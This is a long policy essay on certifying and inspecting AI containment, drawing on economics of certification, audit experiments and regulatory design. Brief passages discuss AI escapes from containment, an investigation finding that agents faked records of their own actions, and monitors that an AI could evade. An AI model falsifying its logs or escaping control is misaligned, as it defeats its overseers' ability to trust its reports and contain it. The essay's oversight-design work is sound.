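The advantage of pass/fail over exact scores disappears when applying is cheap. In this example, exact scores are more informative if applying costs less than about 31 points. A $10M application for a certificate that can save $45M costs about 22 points, so exact scores would be better than pass/fail, though honors grading would still beat both. If the law made assessment compulsory, the certifier would not need to attract applicants. Existing labels follow this pattern. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, only five gave more than a few grades, while all five compulsory labels did.

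*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) also finds that a less precise test can inform the market better, in this case when sellers do not know their own quality. A profit-seeking certifier chooses a precise test and sets a fee so high that only some sellers buy it. Sellers with bad results can then withhold them and pass as untested. A regulator that controls the test but not the fee can do better by merging all results below a cutoff and revealing the rest exactly. The certifier then finds it profitable to sell to everyone.

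Asseyer and Weksler note that credit ratings have about twenty steps but cover only about half of US municipal bonds, while the Energy Star label has three grades and covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. But the two markets differ in many other ways. Asseyer and Weksler's model also relies on sellers being able to keep a good product instead of selling it cheaply, an option that operators with a duty to insure do not have.

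### The evidence from restaurant hygiene grades

Much of the evidence on published grades comes from Los Angeles County, which began issuing hygiene cards to restaurants in January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants below 70 received a card showing the score itself. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5% where display was compulsory. Revenue, which had not responded to hygiene before, rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and about 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

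The third finding mattered most, because scores can rise simply because inspectors mark more generously, but it has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used hospital records for 1983 to 2009, where the original study had used 1995 to 1999. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak, linked mainly to contaminated eggs from one ranch, had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced and was dying down when they arrived. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

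Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the decline had begun in 1994 and covered ten counties, which fits the end of an outbreak much better than an effect of grading. With two more years of earlier data, they found no sign that grading had reduced admissions.

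Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still evidence that customers respond to grades and that restaurants respond with better scores. But nobody has shown that the cards made food safer. It could be similarly hard to show that an AI certification scheme works, since serious escapes are much rarer than food poisoning.

Later studies suggest that presentation matters too. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring San Francisco restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9% and made restaurants less likely to receive a second one. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to have their grade posted online, and found that they did so after only 58% of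 inspections. Among A-grade restaurants, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves.

### A public verdict and a confidential report

An assessor of containment can publish a short verdict and send the full report in confidence to the regulator and the insurer. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that product-safety certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories already tend to keep exact test results confidential. The public verdict would not show attackers where the weak points are, and the insurer could still base its premium on the details. An operator that cut its risk from 2% to 1% would save $5M a year even if the published verdict was a pass both times.

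A public verdict also makes it harder for an operator to hide the rest of the report. Anyone can see that the report exists, so an operator that refuses to show it to a new insurer cannot claim to have no evidence. The insurer should get the report directly from the assessor, since an operator might pass on only the favorable parts.

Customers, bystanders and rival assessors cannot check a verdict whose reasons are secret, so they have to trust the assessor and the few institutions that read the full report. Regulators can reduce this problem by making the public part of the report as detailed as security allows, with a separate result for each area, such as network isolation, monitoring and weight security. Harbaugh and Rasmusen say that their case for broad grades does not cover products that a single defect makes unacceptable, such as those containing hazardous chemicals. A single defect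 can often make containment unacceptable too, and a system with excellent monitoring could get a good overall grade despite an open network connection.

The assessor also has to state the scope of its public verdict. In the earlier safety-case example, most of the risk lay in contractors' environments. An assessor that examined only the operator's own environments could truthfully report excellent containment, and an insurer that assumed this covered the whole company would charge $2.5M instead of $27.5M. A usable certificate would name the systems, sites and models that the assessor examined, the standard it applied, the dates and the assurance level. It would also list what the assessor left out and why, because an insurer should be more suspicious of an area the operator closed to the assessor than of one the assessor had no time to examine.

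An operator that can hide failed assessments can retry without penalty. But publishing each failure immediately could draw attackers to a weakness before the operator has repaired it. A confidential register of all attempts, open to regulators and insurers, would avoid that risk and still let an insurer see, for example, that a certificate followed four failures.

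## Inspections and penalties after certification

Once an operator is certified, the assessor's problem changes from mainly hidden quality to mainly hidden effort. In the running example, a certified operator pays a $5M premium and spends $20M a year on strong containment. It could keep the low premium and save the $20M by leaving alerts unread and network checks undone. Even an honest operator will change its models, permissions and contractors, sometimes within weeks, and the certificate may then describe systems the operator no longer runs.

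### How quickly a certificate goes out of date

The best measurements of how models change after an audit are of bias, not containment. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked commercial language models to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the audit a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but its biases had changed. It favored founders from elite universities by about a fifth less than before and no longer favored French names. The overall change was statistically significant, but no change in an individual bias was significant under the strictest test.

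Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, customers got three months instead of six. Some changes leave a model's name and weights unchanged. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights. A certificate that identified only the model would not have reflected that change.

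An operator knows when it changes its own systems, but its insurer, like the customers in this study, does not.

Every model did favor founders from elite universities in all sixteen runs, so this general conclusion lasted longer than the measurements of particular models. Certificates can also last longer if they cover something more general. StartISO's *Module 5*, a training course, says that certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, are valid for three years, with a check in each of the first two. These certificates cover a company's management system, which changes slowly. But UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) warn that such a certificate does not guarantee the safety of any specific AI system. A containment certificate has to cover specific systems, so it will go out of date sooner.

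### Changes that should trigger reassessment

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each aspect of an operator's work as often as it tends to change. Assessors would examine governance and general security once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Automated tools would monitor configurations and model behavior continuously. The certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the assessor would flag or downgrade the certificate if those conditions changed materially. There is no agreement yet on which changes count as material.

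One way to decide is to record what each piece of evidence depends on. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, describes a register that lists, for each test result, the configuration used, a review date and the events that would invalidate the result. After a change, a result might still stand, need a person to confirm it, or require a new test. If an operator moved some test environments to a new contractor, for example, the assessor would have to repeat the network tests but could keep its findings on the security of the weights.

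Even if the operator has not changed the system, *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would let the issuer suspend or revoke its certificate after a material incident, when evidence proves inaccurate or incomplete, or when regulators change their thresholds.

Existing and proposed schemes mostly schedule inspections at regular intervals. Schellman, an audit firm, says that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, involves quarterly tests of their behavior. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor. According to the analysis site PolicyRisk, the IVO would assess the developer at least every six months. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says the IVO could also demand unredacted records at any time. This power matters because an operator that knows the date of its next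 inspection can let its measures lapse after one visit and restore them just before the next.

### Which reports to check

Inspections are expensive, so an assessor has to choose where to use them. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyzes this choice for an investor in a business. Only the owner knows how much the business has earned, and the investor can find out only through a costly audit. An owner who won't be audited would report whatever earnings led to the smallest payment, so the payment has to be the same fixed sum whenever there is no audit. The investor audits only when the owner claims to be unable to pay that sum. An ordinary loan works this way, since the lender collects a fixed amount and examines the books only after a default.

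The general lesson is to check the reports that save the reporter money. In certification, reporting that nothing has changed saves money because it keeps the premium at $5M. An operator that admits a lapse will pay more, so the assessor has little reason to doubt the admission but should still check the repair. Most operators will report no change, however, and checking every such report would be very expensive.

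Townsend showed that random audits can cost less than a fixed rule for when to audit. If an audit is certain and a liar loses everything, lying is much worse than telling the truth, so the investor can save money by auditing a little less often without making lying worthwhile. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) found random audits to be optimal in very general circumstances and recommended rewarding people whose reports prove truthful.

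Random inspections can still target some operators more than others. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models an authority that can audit only some of the people it deals with, and finds that the best scheme uses targeted random audits. An assessor of containment might inspect operators more often if they have just released a more capable model and report that their measures needed no changes.

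### How often to inspect

In the running example, suppose an inspection finds a lapse half the time and the penalty is $1M a day. A year-long lapse then costs the operator $365M if an inspector finds it. The yearly probability of inspection has to be at least 20/(0.5 × 365), or about 11%, to cancel the $20M saving. A regulator could achieve this by inspecting 11 of every 100 operators, chosen at random each year.

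The table shows how the required probability depends on the penalty and on how often an inspection finds the lapse.

| Penalty for a year's lapse | Inspection finds 25% of lapses | Finds 50% | Finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $365M | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| $100M | 80% | 40% | 22% |
| $45M | not enough | 89% | 49% |
| $30M | not enough | not enough | 74% |

Losing the certificate for a year costs an operator $45M in higher premiums. If that were the only penalty, the regulator would have to inspect almost every operator every year. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1M is too small to appear in the table.

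The 11% also assumes that the penalty covers a full year. If the penalty covers only the time from the start of the lapse until an inspector finds it, and the visit can come on any day, the average penalty is about half as large. The required probability then rises to about 21%, even though the operator also loses its savings for the rest of the year.

Raising a penalty beyond what the operator can pay has no further effect. A company with $30M to lose faces an expected penalty of at most $15M from one inspection a year that finds half of all lapses, so it still gains by letting its measures lapse. Two independent inspections a year would find 75% of lapses and raise the expected penalty to $22.5M, which is enough to deter it. The regulator could instead follow Mookherjee and Png's advice by inspecting every such company once a year and paying $10M to those that pass. A company that let its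 measures lapse would then risk losing the reward as well as its own $30M, for an expected loss of $20M.

### The inspection game

These calculations assume that the regulator sets an inspection rate and keeps to it. If inspectors decide for themselves whether a visit is worthwhile, higher penalties can have a surprising effect.

Suppose a visit costs the inspector $1M, and exposing a lapse earns it $10M in fees or reputation. Since a visit finds only half of lapses, it pays for itself only if at least 20% of operators have let their measures lapse. If fewer have, inspectors stop visiting and more operators let their measures lapse, while if more have, inspectors visit everyone and operators restore their measures. The only stable outcome is that 20% of operators lapse and inspectors visit 11% of all operators.

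If the penalty doubles to $730M, half as much inspection is enough to deter operators, so inspectors visit only 5.5% of operators. But 20% of operators still lapse, because that share depends only on the inspectors' costs and rewards. Doubling the inspectors' reward to $20M would halve it to 10%.

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this reasoning with 196 people over 30 rounds. Half of them could steal from one another, with the thief gaining 5 points and the victim losing 10. The others could spend 5 points to inspect someone and earned 10 if they caught a thief. The penalty for theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. In theory, the higher penalty should have reduced the inspection rate from 83% to 20% and left the theft rate at 50%.

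When the penalty rose, theft and inspection both fell. Theft fell more, and inspection fell less than the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfect strategists. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the theory's other prediction, that larger rewards for inspectors reduce theft. In a test with 200 people, larger rewards did reduce theft, but they also led to more inspections, which the theory did not predict.

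Heavier penalties therefore probably deter some lapses, but we cannot tell from the experiments how far inspectors of AI companies would relax. Companies and professional inspectors deal with each other for years and may learn to anticipate each other better than laboratory subjects do. Certifiers may also skip visits for other reasons, as TRUSTe did with its annual recertifications.

A legal minimum inspection rate would avoid much of the problem, provided someone checked that the visits took place. Counting the lapses inspectors report is not enough, since a low count may mean that operators behave well or that inspectors do little. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only the number of offenders caught. In that model, raising the expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because the authority can no longer get its agent to monitor as intensively.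 A regulator could instead record every visit and sometimes plant a harmless fault, with the operator's consent, to see whether inspectors find it.

AI developers face a similar problem when they train one model to check another. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that stronger penalties for a model's errors also weaken the checker's incentive to look for them. They repeatedly adjusted both models' rewards during training, which reduced made-up answers on programming tasks by up to 52%.

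### Making it cheaper to report a fault

Inspectors don't have to find lapses that operators report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that lighter penalties for violators who report themselves can save inspection costs without encouraging violations. A violator will report if the penalty after reporting is no higher than the expected penalty for staying quiet. If the regulator sets the two equal, breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, and inspectors can concentrate on operators that have not reported.

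In the running example, an operator that hides a year-long lapse has about a 5.5% chance of paying $365M, or an expected penalty of $20M. The operator will therefore report the lapse if the regulator charges no more than $20M for a reported one. Suppose 20 of 100 operators report lapses. The regulator then has to inspect 11% of the other 80, or about nine operators instead of eleven. This saves about $2M a year, since each inspection costs $1M or more. The earlier warning is probably worth more than that, because the operator can repair the fault before an AI escapes through it.

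Other areas of law already penalize failure to report incidents. US law punishes companies that fail to report a release of hazardous substances, in addition to any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident.

Penalizing operators that report faults too harshly can discourage reporting. Suppose a regulator charges no fine for a reported fault but withdraws the operator's certificate for a year. Reporting then costs the operator $45M in higher premiums. An operator that hides the fault risks both the fine and the certificate, but with a 5.5% chance of discovery, its expected loss is only about $22M. It would do better to repair the fault quietly, and neither the insurer nor other operators would learn from it. If the regulator suspended the certificate only until the operator proved that the repair worked, and this took two months,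 reporting would cost $7.5M, which is less than the expected loss from hiding the fault.

Operators may have faults they don't know about, but Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done. Penalizing operators for the faults they find discourages them from looking. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a serious hidden fault, and a thorough search costs $1M. If it does not search, its expected penalty is 10% of $20M, or $2M. Searching is worthwhile only if the penalty for reporting what it finds is below $10M. But if that penalty were $10M, an operator could save $20M by deliberately neglecting its measures, report the lapse and still profit. The lower penalty should therefore apply only to honest mistakes that the operator finds and repairs promptly. The regulator should also make some checks after each report, because an operator could admit a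 small fault to draw attention away from a larger one.

### Employees as inspectors

An employee can reveal a lapse that an outside inspector would miss. In the running example, a 5.5% chance that someone inside reports a year-long lapse deters the operator as much as inspecting 11% of operators at random. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty from these reports alone is $73M. That chance also gives the operator a strong reason to report the lapse before an employee does.

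That chance depends on how the law and the company treat people who speak up. SB 53, for example, does not protect contractors. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected whistleblower channels at the highest levels of assurance, along with bounties. A bounty of even 5% of a $365M fine would pay an employee about $18M, which might make up for a lost career. It might also attract false accusations, so the regulator would need to verify each claim before acting on it.

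Companies often prefer that employees report problems internally. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) notes that they have an incentive to keep misconduct under control and play it down, even when the law requires them to disclose it. They also have legitimate reasons to investigate an allegation before making it public. A deadline for passing serious reports to the assessor would leave time for an investigation. Without a deadline, managers can use an internal channel to learn which employees might talk.

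### Whether a changing system can be certified

Some critics object to certification itself. In *Certified Uncertain*, Depp argues that no finite set of tests can establish how a changing AI system will behave with every user, tool and setting, and that governments should not grant permission to operate based on tests done at one point in time. He cites the Hugging Face breach, which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated as outsiders. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. AI agents, which were sometimes unreliable, did much of the work, and the investigators reached only preliminary conclusions.

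Depp wants developers to test continuously, as drug manufacturers monitor production instead of relying only on samples of the finished product. His objection applies most strongly to a certificate that remains valid whatever happens next. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that testing before an irrevocable certificate is issued cannot limit what a patient attacker does afterward, but continued monitoring with the power to revoke the certificate can.

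Continuous monitoring also makes small penalties more effective. A lapse saves the operator about $55,000 a day. If monitoring has a 10% chance of detecting it each day, the lapse will last ten days on average and save about $550,000. A $1M fine would then be enough to deter it, even for a company that could never pay $365M. An annual inspection that finds half of all lapses would need a penalty of at least $40M to deter the same lapse.

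But this works only for lapses that the monitoring can detect. Software can report that a network connection has opened or that a log has stopped recording, but it is much less able to determine whether the person who receives an alert at night understands it.

The records can also be false. Depp reports that the investigators found agents had successfully faked records of their own actions in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Monitoring therefore has to use records that neither the AI nor the operator can alter, as it would at AAL-4, the highest assurance level. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 audits infeasible in January 2026. Until they are feasible, assessors will still have to make surprise visits to test the monitoring, for example by opening a forbidden connection and timing how long the operator takes to close it.

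## Who chooses and pays the assessor

Access to evidence and surprise inspections help only if the assessor reports what it finds. In many industries, the company being assessed chooses the assessor, pays it and can replace it the following year. In the running example, a false certificate would save a weak operator $45M a year, far more than the assessor would earn from an honest AAL-2 audit, which costs about $1M.

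### When reputation prevents bribery

An assessor that sells one false certificate may lose all its later customers. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out when this risk is enough to keep a certifier honest. In the model, a new producer arrives in each period with a product whose quality is between 0 and 1. The certifier can examine the product for a fee, or skip the examination and sell the producer the top grade for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and if it does not match the certificate, they never trust the certifier again.

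The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much as the largest bribe it could get. If examinations cost nothing, the most profitable fee is 0.25, which brings in an average of 0.125 per period, while a producer with a poor product would pay up to 0.75 for the top grade. The certifier then stays honest only if it values a profit in the next period at 86% or more of the same profit today. At a fee of 0.29, about 85% is enough. The higher fee slightly reduces the certifier's profits, but it also reduces the bribe, because some better products now go uncertified. Buyers therefore think more highly of uncertified products, and a producer gains less by cheating.

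The more future customers a certifier has, the more it would lose by being dishonest. Strausz therefore concludes that honest certification requires high fees and works best when one certifier has all the business.

Buyers in the model always learn the truth, but an AI operator's insurer seldom would. Suppose an assessor earns a profit of $2M a year, so its business is worth about $20M at an interest rate of 10%. If it certifies a weak operator, there is a 10% chance that an escape during the year exposes the false verdict. The assessor's expected loss is only $2M, while the operator could afford a bribe of $45M. The assessor's business would have to be worth $450M for the expected loss to match that bribe. Even an escape would not prove dishonesty, since strong operators have escapes too.

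Strausz considers actual cases of capture relatively rare, but they do not always involve a bribe. In January 2002, the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had run 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease. The laboratory mainly wanted to cut its costs, and producers knew that its testing was sloppy.

An assessor's employee who hopes to work for an operator later also has a reason to be lenient. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that this kind of influence needs no explicit agreement, because both sides can go by past behavior and industry norms. Whistleblower protection and other measures against bribery therefore do little to stop it.

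*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows that less precise verdicts can shrink bribes. Suppose half of all products are good and worth 100, and the rest are worthless. If verdicts are exact, a bad producer would pay up to 100 for the top grade. If the certifier instead gives four in ten good products the same low grade as the bad ones, buyers will pay about 29 for a product with the low grade, so a bad producer would pay only about 71 for the top grade. In their model, a certifier that cares only moderately about future profits can stay honest with imprecise verdicts but not with exact ones. For AI containment, this remedy would deny some operators with strong containment a certificate they deserved.

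### Shopping for a verdict

An operator that can consult several assessors and publish only the verdict it likes has no need to corrupt any of them. Credit ratings have a similar problem. Agencies such as Moody's rate bonds for the benefit of investors, but since the 1970s the bond issuers have paid for the ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an issuer that sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it.

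In the model, some investors allow for this conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. An agency weighs the fee for a good rating against the damage to its reputation if the bond defaults. It inflates ratings more when many investors trust them, when defaults are unlikely, and when the issuer brings a lot of repeat business. Repeat business mattered a great deal before the 2007–09 financial crisis. In one sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages, 12 firms accounted for 80% of the business.

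A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives issuers another chance to get a good rating. Bolton and colleagues found that two agencies often serve the market worse than one. They cite research that found the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor to the two largest.

Paying only for good verdicts would also stop application costs from deterring weak operators. In the running example, a weak operator with a 10% chance of passing will not pay $10M in advance for an average saving of $4.5M. If it owes the $10M only when it passes, its average cost falls to $1M, so applying becomes worthwhile.

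In 2008, New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies agreed that issuers must pay in advance. In the model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop around unless every rating they request becomes public. Bolton and colleagues add that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into its work, so someone may also need to check its methods. For containment, the confidential register of all attempts described earlier would deal with shopping, at least for the insurers and regulators who can see it.

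Insurers that lose money on false certificates have good reason to be suspicious of certificates, but others who rely on them may have to accept any that the law recognizes. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, describe how this happened in finance. From 1973, US financial rules increasingly relied on ratings from a few approved agencies, but the government did not supervise those agencies and shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. Two of them, Moody's and S&P, gave California's Orange County the highest possible rating a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Although investors value accuracy, issuers pay for the ratings and are drawn to lenient agencies. When errors in its ratings damaged S&P's reputation, the company recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

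### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment rules change what assessors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to commission a yearly environmental audit and submit it to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new license every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licenses.

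But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements.

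The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
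- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates in the air, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

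Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common. The drop was not due to better auditors joining, because the fifteen firms that worked under both systems in the second year reported more pollution at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had chosen them. Some false reporting continued. At plants with assigned auditors, 39% of particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

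The plants also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved these for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

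The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors jumped when the auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but no group of plants had the other three changes without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get work, even with repeat readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

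### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

Cost would not be a serious obstacle. If an audit costs $1M and the regulator repeats one in five, the average cost is $1.2M per operator, far less than the $45M difference in premiums. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool. An AI scheme could collect a levy from every operator, as long as no operator could withhold its payment after a bad verdict.

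Random assignment is harder because it needs enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few organizations can examine a frontier AI company. Some of those would have to decline because of existing contracts or personal ties. If only three assessors were available, an operator would know that each would return every few years, so it could try to win favor with all of them.

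Repeating the measurement is harder still. A second team can measure a chimney's smoke ten days later with the same equipment. But when two competent teams attack the same test environment, one may find a way out that the other misses, so a different result does not show that the first team was lenient. Repeat visits are more useful for questions with definite answers, such as which network connections were open or which computers were monitored. For other questions, the regulator could plant harmless faults, as suggested earlier for checking inspectors. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory but did not need it, because pollution varies enough on its own.

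Paying assessors for accuracy also requires many observations. In Gujarat, auditors' scores averaged the readings for nine pollutants. But if a regulator repeats one in five audits of 20 AI operators, it gets four comparisons a year across all assessors, which is too few to tell careful assessors from lucky ones.

Repeat audits would not stop a large bribe either. Suppose a repeat exposes a false certificate half the time. Repeating one audit in five then raises the total chance of exposure from 10% to 19%, which raises the expected loss for the assessor with a $20M business from $2M to $3.8M. If the regulator repeated every audit, the expected loss would still be only $11M. Deterring bribes of up to $45M calls for criminal penalties. Repeat audits work better against ordinary leniency and corner-cutting, which were the main problems in Gujarat.

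The new audits also worked because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Accurate reports on AI containment would similarly work only if an insurer or regulator made weak containment expensive for the operator.

### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield, who both had positions at OpenAI at the time, proposed a "regulatory market" in which companies choose their own assessors but the government controls those assessors. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every company must hire one of these regulators but may switch to another. The regulators develop the detailed rules and tests, and may have the power to impose fines or require audits.

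In this system, private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience, while the government holds them all to the same results. Clark and Hadfield expect profit to attract the money and engineers that public agencies lack. The government might also have only five or ten private regulators to oversee, instead of a thousand companies.

Frontier AI fits this plan less well than self-driving cars do. There are only a handful of developers, so the government would have about as many private regulators to oversee as companies. Clark and Hadfield themselves warn that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market. Results are also harder to measure. An assessor with five strong clients has a 95% chance of a year without an escape, but one with five weak clients has a 59% chance. The government would learn little from a year without an escape, so it would have to examine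 the assessors' work directly.

The threat of losing a license must also be credible. Clark and Hadfield note that so many financial rules came to depend on the approved rating agencies that the government could hardly take away their status. An AI assessor that certified most frontier developers could become similarly hard to remove, because revoking its license would put every certificate it had issued in doubt.

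The Medical Device Single Audit Program is a more encouraging example. Manufacturers pay private auditors, and regulators from five countries accept the results. Program officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors' work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge how well the program worked, but they hoped an auditor would find it hard to capture several governments at once.

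### Why bounties fail

A government that wants thorough private regulators might pay them for each violation they catch. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, show how this can fail. In their model, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A careless one never does, but it spends one unit less. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safe to be.

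The table compares the regulator's average profit under a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught with its average profit under what the paper calls a vigilant incentive. In the second scheme, the government pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company.

| Companies' behavior | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant incentive, thorough regulator | Vigilant incentive, careless regulator |
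|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

When companies adjust their behavior to how thorough their regulator is, a thorough regulator has no violations to catch. It never collects a bounty for catching them, however large, so regulators become careless and companies become unsafe. The vigilant incentive instead pays thorough regulators for preventing violations and takes the payment away from careless ones. When companies adjust in this way, this incentive works if the payment exceeds the money a regulator saves by being careless.

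Even with vigilant incentives, a careless regulator earns more than a thorough one if companies are safe anyway, so regulators can still become complacent and allow unsafe behavior to return. In simulations, many but not all regulators became thorough. A larger payment would make more of them thorough, but would also slow companies down unnecessarily when the risks were low.

For containment, the main difficulty is finding out what an assessor missed. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1M more than a careless one, and the government learns of only one missed fault in ten. The assessor then profits from being thorough only if it would lose more than $10M when caught, which is many times the price of the audit. Bova and colleagues stress that the government would need strong monitoring capacity of its own. Their model also matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out a company's ability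 to shop for a careless one, which the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield propose would allow.

### Public, assigned and chosen assessors

Governments can also assess safety measures themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, from nuclear cybersecurity to company accounts, and distinguishes four kinds of auditor.

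| Auditor | Independence | Resources and access |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Answers to the public | Slow to expand, but can have legal powers and security clearance |
| Private firm that a public body appoints | Wants the public body to choose it again | Has specialists, but public tendering is slow |
| Private firm that the company chooses | Has a reason to be lenient so that the company will rehire it | Has specialists and can expand quickly |
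| The company's own staff | Serve the company's interests | Know the product and have full internal access |

Public bodies tended to do more of the assessment where failures could harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the evidence was sensitive, and also in industries with few companies. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies help collect the evidence and judge it themselves. For radio equipment, which is less dangerous and comes in far more varieties, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises them.

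Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of advanced AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. They would leave most audits of company governance and security to private firms under public supervision. Containment audits are partly security audits, but the study's criteria seem to favor public or publicly appointed assessors for them, because the evidence is sensitive, the risk is uncertain and the harm falls on outsiders. However, Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in each industry without measuring how well it works. They also estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit AI.

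A regulator's official responsibility for safety checks can hide how much of the checking it delegates, as in aviation. Stein and colleagues rank aviation among the industries with the most public involvement, but Clark and Hadfield describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had handed much of the checking to manufacturers. Before 2004, the FAA appointed engineers who reported directly to it, though the manufacturer paid them. Under the later system, a unit inside the company selected and managed the people who did the checks.

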